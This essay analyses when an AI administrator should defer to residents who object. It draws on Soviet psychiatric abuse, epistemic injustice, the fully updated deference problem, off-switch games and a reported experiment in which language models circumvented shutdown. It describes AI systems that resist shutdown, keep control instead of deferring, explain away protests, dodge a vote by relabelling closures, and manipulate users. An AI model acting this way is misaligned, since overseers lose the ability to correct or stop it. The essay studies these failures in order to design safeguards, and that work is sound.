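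*Sluggish schizophrenia in the modern classification of mental illness* (1989), an account from the Soviet side, traces the diagnosis to Eugen Bleuler's work in 1911 and to Soviet research on "soft" forms of schizophrenia in the 1930s. Soviet psychiatrists did not invent it for the secret police, and some doctors who used it may well have believed in it.

The mathematician Leonid Plyushch joined a human rights group and wrote an open letter protesting a political trial. The authorities arrested him in 1972, and after a year in prison he was diagnosed with sluggish schizophrenia and "reformist delusions", according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry*. *By any Other Name …* quotes his account of a second examination, for which the health ministry sent Snezhnevsky, whose school had defined the diagnosis. Plyushch asked for objective tests and for a psychiatrist whom he or his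 wife trusted. Snezhnevsky replied that brain recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing, and asked why Plyushch had no confidence in the doctors present. Snezhnevsky thus accepted no outside evidence that could have shown the diagnosis was wrong.

Besides well-known dissidents, people who pestered local officials about neglected civic needs could end up on a psychiatric ward, according to *Cold War in Psychiatry* (2011). Someone who campaigned persistently to reopen four rural clinics would have fitted that description.

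Psychiatrists abroad contested the diagnosis for years. In 1977, delegates from 63 countries met in Honolulu and voted narrowly to condemn the political abuse of psychiatry, while Soviet delegates called the charges "preposterous". The World Psychiatric Association effectively expelled the Soviet society in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. But foreign critics had little chance to examine the patients until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted an official American delegation. The Americans chose whom to interview from cases where they suspected a political motive. They picked four hospitals to inspect only a week before they arrived, according to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights*.

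William Carpenter, a psychiatrist on the delegation, later told Psychiatric News (*‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive*) that his four-person team thought none of the people they interviewed had schizophrenia or any other psychotic illness, though some had milder symptoms. He remembered one robust, assertive man in his fifties who might have been slightly grandiose, or might have made a charismatic politician in another country. Because the Americans had looked for suspicious cases, their findings do not show how often the diagnosis was wrong in general, only that it was wrong in some cases where Soviet psychiatry had insisted it was right.

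The delegation also found that "unitary activity", a strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform, counted as a symptom. So did "failure to adapt to society", which in one patient's case meant that he could not live in society without being arrested for his behavior. If commitment to reform is a symptom, a dissident who keeps arguing for it provides further evidence of his illness. The state could also create evidence of the second symptom at any time by arresting him again.

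An AI administrator would not imprison anyone or inject them with drugs. In *Political Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union and in China*, Bonnie (2002) sees psychiatric detention of healthy people as an especially pernicious form of repression because it adds fraud to the violation of their rights. An administrator with a bad error model might be sincere, but that would not help the residents much if the AI counted persistence as evidence of bias, or if nobody outside the system could test its labels. The dissident psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman told Carpenter that less well-trained doctors outside Moscow could not question a diagnosis that came from the capital. An administrator that applied one error model to every clinic in the country would leave even less room for a second opinion.

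Carpenter thought Soviet psychiatrists could have misused any diagnostic manual, including the American one, because no system of diagnosis stops someone determined to apply it for political ends. A careful list of cognitive biases is open to the same abuse.

### Discounted for who they are

So far, the case against a bad error label has been that it leads to bad policy. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker identifies a different harm, which she calls testimonial injustice. A person suffers it when a listener gives their word less credibility than it deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite the evidence in his favor.

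Robinson loses his freedom, and Fricker argues that the jury also wrongs him as a knower, someone who can tell others something true. She regards this capacity as central to a person's dignity. The wrong does not depend on the outcome. Suppose the merger is good for the district, and the administrator ignored the objections because its error model predicts that rural people resist change. The expected-value calculation shows no loss, since the administrator made the right choice, but the villagers still have a legitimate complaint about how it treated them.

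Giving an objection less weight is not always unjust in this sense. An AI that discounts an objection because it rests on a false belief about hospital fees is responding to what the person said, not to who she is. Fricker also excludes innocent errors, such as when misleading evidence leads an unprejudiced listener to misjudge a speaker's reliability. By that test, the Scottish respondents whose reasons Consult overlooked did not suffer testimonial injustice unless the errors reflected some prejudice about who they were.

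The danger grows when an AI estimates reliability by group. Suppose it assigns a noise level of 0.5 to people in the town and 5 to people in the villages. Ten villagers then count as much as one person in town, so 50 approvals from the town would cancel 500 objections from the villages that are losing their clinics.

Whether a machine can commit testimonial injustice is debatable. Fricker thinks of prejudice as a judgment that resists contrary evidence because of some emotional investment, and an error model presumably has no emotions. Arguably, the AI has only inherited the prejudices of its designers or of the people whose writing it learned from. But an error model can resist contrary evidence without emotion, as when an AI records every protest as further proof of manipulation. The effect on the villagers is the same, because the AI doubts them based on where they live and nothing they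 say can change its assessment.

Villagers may in fact misjudge hospitals more often, in which case the lower weight is accurate and involves no prejudice. But the evidence for this would come from past cases in which somebody decided that the villagers were wrong, and in the example of the 200 changes, ten disputed verdicts were enough to reverse the AI's decision. Even an accurate average would be unfair to a village nurse who knows more about the hospital than anyone in town.

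Fricker also describes people who are trusted so little that nobody asks for their views. An administrator that expects villagers' answers to be almost pure noise has little reason to pay for a survey, so it will never collect the answers that could show it had underestimated the villagers.

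## When the AI believes it has already learned what people want

An AI administrator may stop consulting people because it expects only noise from them, or because it thinks it already knows their answers. In an assistance game, the AI lets people overrule it because they know something about their own wants that it doesn't, and everything it learns from them shrinks that advantage. Once it expects to learn nothing more from their objections, it has no reason left to defer to them, even if it still has doubts. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

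### A protest the AI saw coming

Suppose the administrator studies the district for two years before the clinic merger. It still puts the probability that the merger would harm residents at 10%, but it is now 95% sure that they will march. When they do, its estimate can hardly move, because

probability of harm after a protest ≤ probability of harm before it / probability of the protest

The limit holds because harm and a protest together can't be more probable than harm alone. Here the limit is 0.10 / 0.95, or 10.5%. The AI restores the clinics only if the probability of harm reaches 50%, so a protest can change its decision only if the AI gave that protest a probability of 20% or less beforehand. In the original example, it gave the protest a probability of 13.5%.

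Discounting the march is harmless if the AI predicted it from evidence it had already counted. Perhaps it polled residents in the spring, found most of them opposed, and raised its estimate of harm to 10%. Giving the autumn march full weight would then count the same objections twice. But the AI might have predicted the march because its error model implies that people so attached to their doctors would march against any merger, in which case it never counted their objections. The forecast and the 10% estimate are the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to check whether the estimate moved after the poll to tell them apart.

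### Learning from residents without yielding to them

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is right. It starts acting on the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. If people would do fairly well without the AI, by whichever of the other two is right, shutting down looks better to it than pursuing a compromise between them. But avoiding shutdown, finding out which of the two is right, and pursuing that one looks better still.

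Suppose the AI in the district thinks residents care most about one of three things: surgery, familiar doctors or care close to home. It merges the clinics to improve surgery, and the protest convinces it that it guessed wrong. The table gives the value of its options. The AI plans better than the residents do, so its plan is worth 10 if it serves what they care about most, while their own plan is worth 6. Finding out what they want causes a delay that lowers the value by 1.

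| What the AI does after the protest | If residents want familiar doctors | If they want care close to home | If they want something the AI never considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for familiar doctors | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans for care close to home | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Compromises between the two | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hands control back to residents | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps control, finds out which they want, and plans for it | 9 | 9 | 0 |

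The AI considers only the first two possibilities. Guessing is worth 5 on average. Handing back control is better, but keeping control and learning more is better still. The AI drops the merger because of the protest, but the residents have no say in what replaces it. If they want something the AI never considered, they lose the 6 they could have had by running things themselves. The AI would hand back control only if it gave that possibility a probability above one third.

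Arbital adds that an AI can anticipate this. If it expects to know better than the residents in two years, it has a reason to resist them now, while it is still unsure.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn which account is right. But people are worth deferring to only if their behavior reflects what they want, and if it does, the AI can learn from watching them. If the AI couldn't learn which account is right from any observation, it would just act on its average estimate.

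### Could the AI be wrong for good?

The argument loses much of its force if the AI's list contains the truth and the AI interprets the evidence correctly. An AI that then refuses to hand back control will usually be right that residents would do worse without it. Defenders of assistance games compare it to a parent who rightly ignores an angry toddler's wish that the parent were dead. But parents can be confident partly because nearly all angry toddlers grow up to agree with them. An AI administrator has no similar record of residents coming to agree with it, and residents who stop complaining may not have changed their minds.

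*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The article's example is an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the color. Russell objects that this could happen only if someone had given every other human goal a probability of zero. He also thinks small errors would be tolerable, because people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts if the AI's account of what they want were accurate enough to deliver 99.9% of the possible value.

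Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects to lose more by waiting for further evidence than it would gain from having it. Suppose the clinic merger would last 30 years, and the AI could postpone it for a year to find out for sure whether it was harmful. If the AI is 90% confident that the merger is good, waiting is worth 0.9 × 29/30 = 0.87 and going ahead at once is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, so it waits. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth 0.957 and going ahead 0.98, so it goes ahead, because the remaining 1% doubt no longer justifies the delay.

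Yudkowsky expects that an AI following any learning rule people now know how to write would stop learning with a badly wrong estimate of what people want. It would then refuse to let people correct the rule. The article concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

An AI administrator seems able to become confident in the wrong view of what residents want, even if it starts with a wide list of possibilities. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an AI could consider every possible preference, observe residents forever, and still settle on the wrong one because of what it assumed at the start. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites similar work by Carey, in which an AI with a wrong prior about people's rationality or values can resist correction even inside an assistance game. Uncertainty about preferences makes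 an AI cautious while it is learning, but how accurately it learns them depends on its model of human error.

Better error models would not help a district whose AI administrator had stopped updating its account of people. This limits the more modest hope that researchers will improve error models about as fast as AI systems improve, so that the best available account is always good enough to act on.

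### Surprise as a warning

Some people think that an AI that reasons well would notice its own mistake. One commenter on the forum post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that no amount of past evidence makes a good Bayesian reasoner impossible to correct. If people try to shut it down, and its model of them gave that a one-in-a-billion chance, it should suspect that it hasn't considered the right explanation. The commenter compares this to physics, where vast evidence for Newton's laws didn't rule out relativity, because most of it fitted both theories.

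The post's author replies that the real problem is fully updated deference. The commenter rejects that as an impossible demand, because no rational AI would let people change its mind forever without concluding that they were confused. The commenter thinks the AI would eventually treat people's objections only as data, but would not stop listening unless they kept making unreasonable demands.

The commenter's AI would allow for the possibility that an objector was "confused, drunk, or actually upset about something else". This allowance can remove nearly all of the surprise from a protest, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose the administrator has become practically certain that the merger is good, and thinks that clear-headed residents would march against a good merger one time in a billion. Each bit of surprise corresponds to a halving of the probability, so a one-in-a-billion march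 carries about 30 bits.

| Probability that residents are confused in a way that would make them march | Probability of the march | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in a billion | 30 bits |
| 1% | About 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 20% | About 20% | 2.3 bits |

With a 1% allowance for confusion, a protest that should have made the AI doubt its whole account becomes something it expects about once every hundred policies. Repeated protests may not help. If the AI assumes confusion comes and goes by chance, thirteen separate marches at the 20% setting would add up to 30 bits of surprise. But if it treats confusion as a lasting trait, it concludes from the first march that the residents are confused, and then largely expects the later ones.

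In the commenter's scenario, the AI also talks to the people who want to stop it and finds that they don't seem confused. Talking to them is right, provided the AI can test for confusion without relying on whether they agree with it. It could ask marchers what the hospital charges and when the last bus leaves. If they know as much as the AI does and still object, it should make less allowance for confusion, which makes the protest surprising again.

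A protest might also matter to an AI that learns nothing from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that agents who care about respecting human preferences are unlikely to be indifferent to whether they are evading an order that expresses them. On this view, keeping the merger after residents have asked the AI to stop is a different act from keeping it when nobody has asked, even if the hospital is the same. An administrator that was 95% sure that residents would protest should have considered the harm of overriding them before closing the first clinic.

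### When each side knows something the other does not

So far, the residents' only advantage has been knowing what they want. In a real district, each side also has information about the world that the other lacks. Garber and colleagues study this situation in the partially observable off-switch game. They assume a rational person who shares the AI's goal and can answer its questions without delay or effort. In their file-deletion example, described earlier, the assistant did best by running old code at once and asking only about new code. This works partly because a person who knows the pattern can infer from being asked that the code is new.

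Oddly, this can lead the assistant to consult a person less after she becomes a better judge. In a variant of the example, the person at first knows only whether her operating system is version 1 or version 2. The best plan is for the assistant to ask her about both types of code, which is worth 1 on average. If she learns whether she has version 1.0 or 1.1, the best plan is to run one type without asking and ask only about the other, and the average rises to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also find games in which an AI defers less after losing information, and others in which it goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it is allowed to send one more message.

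If a district published its hospital records to make residents better informed, an optimal administrator could therefore consult residents less often. The expected payoff in the game never falls when both sides make the best use of the extra information. But residents could still lose out in practice because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff may not capture everything the person cares about.

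The game has two simple solutions. If the person can tell the AI everything she has observed, the AI never needs to defer. If the AI can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. Either way, whoever decides has all the information, so the two solutions work equally well if the AI knows what she wants. If the AI is wrong about that, the second is better, because the decision stays with her and she knows what she wants. An AI administrator that thinks it is better informed than the public therefore has a good reason to share its information before it considers overruling anyone.

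Private information can also make silence misleading. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is broken and the stack will probably fall. The robot can either go ahead or ask the operator, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The attempt is worth −840 to her if there is one and +430 if there isn't. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would approve the attempt if the robot asked. The robot therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably falls.

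If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, she would stop it, and Tong calculates that the pair would gain 96 on average. An administrator that had found a staffing crisis at the regional hospital would be in the robot's position. Residents who thought the merger was good on balance would approve it if asked, but their approval would be worth little because they would be judging the average merger, not this one. Routinely consulting them on every policy would not warn them either.

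Designers could also make an AI defer regardless of what it knows. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI several separate objectives, ranks deference above the task it is doing, and proves that such an AI accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file-deletion example, this would presumably lower the average from 1.75 to 1.

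### When the crowd is wrong

That harm can be much greater than the loss of a few files, because large crowds have sometimes opposed measures that saved lives. Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853, and later laws allowed repeated fines for parents who refused. In March 1885 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Leicester against compulsory vaccination. Many of them wrongly believed that the vaccine was useless or worse. Vaccination prevented smallpox, and a worldwide campaign based on it eradicated the disease by 1980. An administrator that had ended vaccination because of the Leicester protest would have let children die of smallpox.

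The protesters were right about some things, though. Doctors often took vaccine material from one child's arm to use on the next, which could spread syphilis and other infections. Leicester also had some success containing outbreaks by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, and the eradication campaign later combined similar methods with vaccination. In 1898 Parliament let parents claim an exemption on grounds of conscience. An AI that dismissed the whole protest as ignorance would have missed the case for making the vaccine safer, even though it was right about the vaccine itself.

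The AI could have kept vaccinating while still counting the protest as evidence. In the original clinic example, the protest raised the probability of harm to 67%. Suppose the AI then obtains records from districts that have already merged their clinics, and finds that patients there live longer and are glad about the change. If such records are 20 times more likely when mergers are good than when they are harmful, the odds of harm fall from 2:1 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%, and the AI keeps the merger.

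Here the AI counted the protest in full but gave the records more weight, whereas an AI that blamed confusion would have explained the protest away. If the records turn out to be unreliable, the first AI goes back to 67% and restores the clinics, while the second goes back to about 10% and does nothing.

To have good reason to overrule residents, the AI would need evidence like this that doesn't depend on its model of their errors and that it hasn't already used to reach its 90% confidence. It would also need to know what the residents are objecting to and whether those other districts are similar to this one. Residents may know more than the AI does about how the districts differ. For example, neighboring hospitals may have had a night bus. If residents march because they think the hospital is dangerous, mortality records are directly relevant to their complaint, and the AI can show them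 the figures.

Smallpox was an easy case in one respect, since parents on both sides wanted their children to live. More survival data can't show that residents are mistaken if they have seen the mortality records, believe them, and still want their clinics back.

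## Rules that keep objection counting as evidence

Designers can restrict what an AI administrator may assume about people who object, or they can give residents part of the decision. A restriction changes only part of the AI's model, so it helps only if the rest is roughly right. Sharing the decision still works when the model is wrong, but it lets residents stop good policies as well as bad ones.

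### Ceilings on noise and suspicion

A ceiling on the noise level (beta) guarantees each objection a minimum weight. If the AI may not assume a beta above 5, and residents' errors are independent, a net margin of 11 objections is always enough to overturn a merger that it thought 90% likely to be good. A ceiling on suspicion matters more, because a protest's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*m*, where *m* is the probability that a campaign would bring out a crowd against a good merger.

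A fixed ceiling on *m* does not restrain a very confident AI. Even the largest protest can change its decision only if

*m* < *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of harm before the protest. When *p* is 10%, *m* has to be below about 11%. When *p* is 1%, *m* has to be below about 1%. So an administrator with an *m* of 5% could give way to an enormous crowd in the first case and would ignore the same crowd in the second. Designers would have to limit its confidence too, perhaps by forbidding it to put the probability of harm from any untried policy below 6%.

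Ceilings also carry a risk because they help people who fake crowds. Suppose harmful mergers always cause a mass protest and good ones do so only when there is a campaign. An AI that ignores every mass protest averages 0.80 per merger. If campaigns would hit 20% of good mergers, an AI that gives way to every mass protest averages 0.72, so too much trust loses 0.08. If campaigns would hit only 5%, giving way averages 0.855, so too much suspicion loses 0.055.

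Experimental evidence weighs against a noise ceiling. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that an AI learned much less accurately when it assumed too little noise, while assuming too much did less damage. They advise erring toward more noise. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) similarly proves that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates what a person could have done learns the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it learns nothing.

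For a robot, learning nothing is usually the safer failure. But Ghosal and colleagues' argument for assuming more noise depends on the AI starting with no favorite among the possible goals. The administrator starts 90% sure the merger is right, so if it learns nothing from the protest, the clinics stay closed.

Measuring the noise would be better than guessing a ceiling. Ghosal and colleagues first gave people four goals that the AI already knew and asked for five responses on each. In simulations, an AI that estimated the noise level this way learned about as well as one that was told the true level, and the method helped even when people had systematic biases. The district could ask residents to choose hospital plans for a fictional patient whose wishes they had read, and count their mistakes. However, noise varies with the kind of feedback, and residents who make mistakes when choosing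 for a stranger may still judge their own clinic well.

### Labels fixed before the announcement

The administrator could also publish its error model before it announces the merger, including how likely it thinks a protest of each size would be after a good merger and after a harmful one. It then could not explain away a march by deciding afterwards that villagers are unusually loss-averse. In the original example, it would publish 90% and 5%, and anyone could work out how far a protest should move its estimate.

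Publication would also expose an AI that no protest can move. A consistent AI's possible future estimates have to average out to its present one:

P(protest) × estimate after protest + P(silence) × estimate after silence = estimate now

In the example, this is 0.135 × 67% + 0.865 × 1.2% = 10%. If silence would lower the AI's estimate that something is wrong, a protest must raise it. An administrator that planned to count silence as support and a march as confusion would contradict itself, and a resident could prove it with arithmetic.

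The drawback is that the AI may learn something relevant after the announcement, such as that the landlord paid for the coaches and lied to the passengers. A sensible rule would let it publicly revise its figures when it has new evidence about how this protest came about, but not because of what the protesters want.

An AI can also commit to a bad label in advance. If it publishes a 95% chance of a march whether a merger is good or harmful, its figures are consistent, but a march can't help distinguish a harmful merger from a good one. So designers should require the AI to name a realistic turnout that would make it reverse the policy. If it can't name one, it shouldn't go ahead on its own authority.

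### The same test for approval

An AI that suspects that protesters are mistaken should apply the same suspicion to people who are content, and to the earlier behavior that made the merger look good.

Suppose the AI began with no view of the merger and reached 90% confidence in it because of how residents used the existing services. It thought this behavior had a 90% probability if a merger would be good for them and 10% if it would be harmful. In the original example, a 10% suspicion of an outside cause cut the protest's likelihood ratio to 6.3, so the AI kept the merger. If the AI applies the same 10% suspicion to the earlier behavior, those probabilities become 91% and 19%, and the behavior justifies only 83% confidence in the merger. The protest then raises the probability of harm to 57%, and the AI restores the clinics.

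Approval that comes after a policy deserves particular care. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster asks why societies should be guided by what people want if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He would say he loses nothing when someone keeps him from them, but he thinks so only because he already expected to go without. Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive preferences.

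According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he treats the change as unconscious, and his definition concerns only how a want arose, not whether the person is badly off. Feminist philosophers have applied the idea to people who adjust to oppressive conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that, because preferences adapt, an AI that follows them could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

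Suppose the protest left the AI's probability that the merger was harmful at 67%, and five years later most residents say in a survey that they are content. If the AI expects that result after 80% of good mergers and 10% of harmful ones, the probability of harm falls to 20%. But people can get used to a two-hour journey, so the AI might instead expect that result after 60% of harmful mergers. The probability of harm then falls only to 60%.

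Doubting contented people can be as high-handed as doubting protesters. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. A resident who comes to like the hospital's doctors because the old doctors have gone may just be making the best of things. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), a paper on disability, discusses the worry that setting aside people's strongly held preferences as unreliable casts doubt on their rationality.

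A symmetric test can also backfire by discrediting everyone. An AI that discounted protest, approval and silence equally would be left with only its starting beliefs, which might be the designers' guesses. The test is useful because an AI that calls protesters confused also weakens its own case for the merger.

### Acting only where the error models agree

The AI could keep several error models instead of choosing one, and act only when the same action is best under all of them. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which relying on a single model goes badly. A person wants one of three things, and the AI can manipulate her before it decides which to provide. Under one model, manipulation garbles her request in a predictable way, while under the other it doesn't affect her request.

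An AI that bets on the more likely account manipulates her and interprets her request according to that account. It can expect more than 2/3 if that account is right but −2/3 if it's wrong, which is worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. If it leaves her alone and does as she asks, it can expect 2/3 whichever account is right.

In the district, the error models would agree less often. After the march, the probability of harm is 67% under a model with no outside cause and 17% under one that gives such a cause a probability of 50%. The AI would restore the clinics based on the first estimate but keep the merger based on the second, so the outcome depends on what it does when the models disagree. If it leaves things as they are, it could close the clinics first and then cite the disagreement as a reason to keep them closed. Designers could prevent this by making the AI return to the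 last arrangement that residents accepted.

Someone also has to choose which models to include. The models would always agree if they were all the administrator's favorites, but they would never all agree on anything if they included Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which residents want the opposite of what they seem to want.

A less obvious problem is that the AI may prefer not to listen. Neth points out that agents that work with ranges of probabilities, and dislike ambiguity, sometimes avoid free information. In the clinic example, both error models gave a 10% probability of harm before the march, so the AI could go ahead. The models give different probabilities once the AI hears the residents, so an AI that wanted to complete the merger would have a reason to skip the consultation.

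### Labels and reasons from outside

A panel that the administrator neither appoints nor pays could decide whether the landlord ran a campaign, or which past protests had been right. Its rulings could change the administrator's decision even if it mostly sided with officials. In the example of the 200 past changes to health services, a protest had a likelihood ratio of 8 based on the officials' verdicts, just short of the 9 needed to restore the clinics. If the panel sided with residents in two of the ten disputed cases, the ratio would rise to 9.2 and the clinics would reopen.

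Panels are slow and expensive, and their members may share the officials' prejudices. They can also miss problems they have no way to see. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that the check for missing features would not detect. A person repeatedly orders the better of two actions, but the AI's categories treat both as the same action, and it always performs the worse one. The AI passes the check because it predicts her orders perfectly. Similarly, the district's records might list a clinic as "open" whether it has a family doctor or a different agency nurse every week. A panel that read only the records would miss this difference, so its members should visit the clinics.

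The panel, or the AI, could also ask protesters for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic, whether to explain what people do or to decide what an AI should do. Reasons are useful even to an AI that gives weight only to preferences, because it can check them. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to an outside cause, so the march has raised the probability of harm only to 17%. The marchers then say that the last bus leaves before afternoon appointments end, and the AI confirms this from the timetable. If such a discovery is ten times as likely after a harmful merger as after a good one, the probability of harm rises to 67%.

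Weighing objections by the reasons people give favors those who explain themselves well, and a language model can now write a fluent argument for any position. The AI should therefore judge a reason by whether it is true and relevant, rather than by how well it is expressed. It should also treat an inarticulate objection as unexplained, not unfounded.

Hearing reasons also does not oblige the AI to act on them, and Neth calls an incentive merely to listen "cold comfort". Designers could require the AI to answer every distinct reason in writing and let the panel judge whether each answer addresses the reason given. The AI would fail if, for example, it kept answering complaints about the bus by discussing surgical outcomes.

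### A stop order that binds

None of these rules helps if the AI has a serious error that it doesn't know about. Carey shows this with a small model of an assistance game. The AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value, and the AI tries to learn it from her orders.

There is a 90% chance that the AI has the right formula for scoring outcomes. Otherwise the formula contains a sign error, so the AI computes 2 + 52 = 54 where the true value is 2 − 52 = −50. It doesn't consider that the formula might be wrong. A faulty AI is uncertain about what she wants, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since it prefers that action in both cases, its uncertainty doesn't make it cautious, and it takes the action whatever she orders.

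In 5% of cases the AI is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the total is negative whatever orders she gives. A stop button makes no difference if the AI can decide whether to obey it, because stopping is worth 0 and the faulty AI expects at least 2 from continuing.

Carey then considers an AI that may have the same fault, but whose programmers have built it to stop when told. The person orders the safe action, and if the AI starts on the risky one, she orders it to stop. She gets 1 if the AI is sound and 0 if it is faulty, so her expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

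An AI administrator could acquire a similar error if someone entered minutes of extra travel as minutes saved. The merger would then look better as journeys got longer, and the AI would have no reason to listen to anyone who asked it to stop. Milli and colleagues' case for letting an AI overrule people assumes that the AI's beliefs about those people are correct. Carey replies that people need a stop button mainly for when those beliefs are wrong.

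The stop order has to reach the AI. If the faulty AI can take a route on which nobody can stop it, it will, and the expected value is negative again. A large reward for stopping makes the AI stop even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing is fragile, because it will accept the stop order if avoiding the button loses slightly more reward than it gains, and avoid the button if the gain is larger. Similarly, an AI administrator that needs a vote for "closures" might avoid the vote by calling them "relocations".

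Carey therefore wants a small, simple stop module whose code people can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Telling an AI to obey is less reliable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 language models, since superseded, that the next step in a series of math problems would shut them down. Three got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, so confusion about the task may have caused some of it.

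Making an AI easy to stop can make it less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls this a "safety tax" and criticizes a method that trains an AI not to care how long it keeps running. Such an AI chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even if it could do far more good in the longer run. An administrator trained this way might be as willing to patch up a clinic for two years as to build a hospital that would last for thirty. A stop module of the kind Carey describes avoids this loss of usefulness when nobody uses it.

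### When an AI would stop without being forced

Carey and Everitt work out when an AI in an assistance game would shut down of its own accord whenever it should, meaning whenever the person would expect to do better without it, given what she knows. They prove that it will do so if four conditions hold:

- It knows from its observations exactly what the person wants.
- It can control whether it shuts down.
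- The person never asks it to shut down when it doesn't need to.
- It knows everything the person has observed.

An AI administrator would meet at most the second condition. Residents know things it doesn't, and they sometimes object to good policies. The first condition also assumes the AI has already solved the problem of inferring preferences.

An AI that shuts down when it should may still disobey the person's requests to stop. A further theorem gives conditions under which it obeys them. The AI must not shut down indiscriminately, and its own action must determine whether it shuts down. Stopping it must not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. It must also remain unsure enough of what she wants that a request to stop could always be right. This last condition is hard to combine with the first one in the list, since an AI that knows exactly what residents want has no such doubt.

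Carey and Everitt therefore also define a standard that depends on how the AI behaves instead of what it knows. The AI must obey every request to stop, make sure people ask it to stop whenever they should, and keep itself safe to stop. They prove that an AI meeting this standard never leaves people worse off on average than the baseline.

Obedience is the easiest requirement for the administrator to meet. Under the second, it can't withhold the staffing figures or frighten residents into silence. Under the third, it can't demolish the old clinics in the first month, because residents would then have to put up with a bad hospital or go without care. Keeping the buildings and some of the staff ready for a year or two would cost money, which the merger is supposed to save.

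Carey and Everitt acknowledge that these requirements can't be checked exactly without knowing the residents' true utility function. An AI that knew it would need few instructions. In practice, designers would have to approximate the requirements, for example by having AI advisers argue against each plan or by favoring changes that people can reverse.

### Evidence or a right

If the administrator knew exactly what residents wanted and was never wrong, then ceilings, labels fixed in advance, symmetric tests, multiple error models and an outside panel would have nothing to correct, because they all treat objection as evidence. A binding vote would still stop the merger, and it can be justified by residents' right to refuse, whether or not refusing is good for them. Hearing people's reasons can be justified both as a source of evidence and as something residents are due, since they may be owed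 a hearing even when the AI learns nothing from it.

Carey's case for a binding stop order is about evidence in a broader sense, because the order protects people from errors in the AI. That argument would weaken as AI systems became more reliable, but the argument from a right would not. Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference with a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she said. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but if she wants it to do as she says, it fails her every time.

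The AI can respect a right to refuse without changing its mind. After losing a vote, the administrator could reopen the clinics and still tell residents that it thought the merger was 90% likely to have helped them. An AI that had to be convinced before it obeyed would have a reason to explain every objection away. Treating every lost vote as proof of harm would also be a mistake, because an AI that did so would have concluded from Leicester that smallpox vaccination was harmful.

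Whether a binding vote improves outcomes depends on how often each side is right. The table assumes that residents are right 80% of the time, whether the merger is good or bad, and that the AI reports 90% confidence.

| How often the AI is really right | Average value if the AI decides | Average value if residents' vote binds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The vote produces a loss of 0.1 per merger if the AI's confidence is accurate and a gain of 0.1 if the AI is overconfident. Residents only have to be right more often than the AI actually is, even if that is less often than the AI estimates for itself. Since the AI can't judge its own accuracy, someone else has to supply its track record.

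The rules of the vote determine who can block a policy. If 100 signatures in a district of 1,000 could veto a merger, the landlord would need to win over only 100 people to block it. If the same signatures only paused it and triggered a vote of all residents, he could still cause a delay, but three months is less than 1% of the thirty years the merger is meant to last. Low turnout could still let an organized minority win the vote. A minimum turnout would prevent that, but it would also let the merger's supporters defeat the objectors by staying home.

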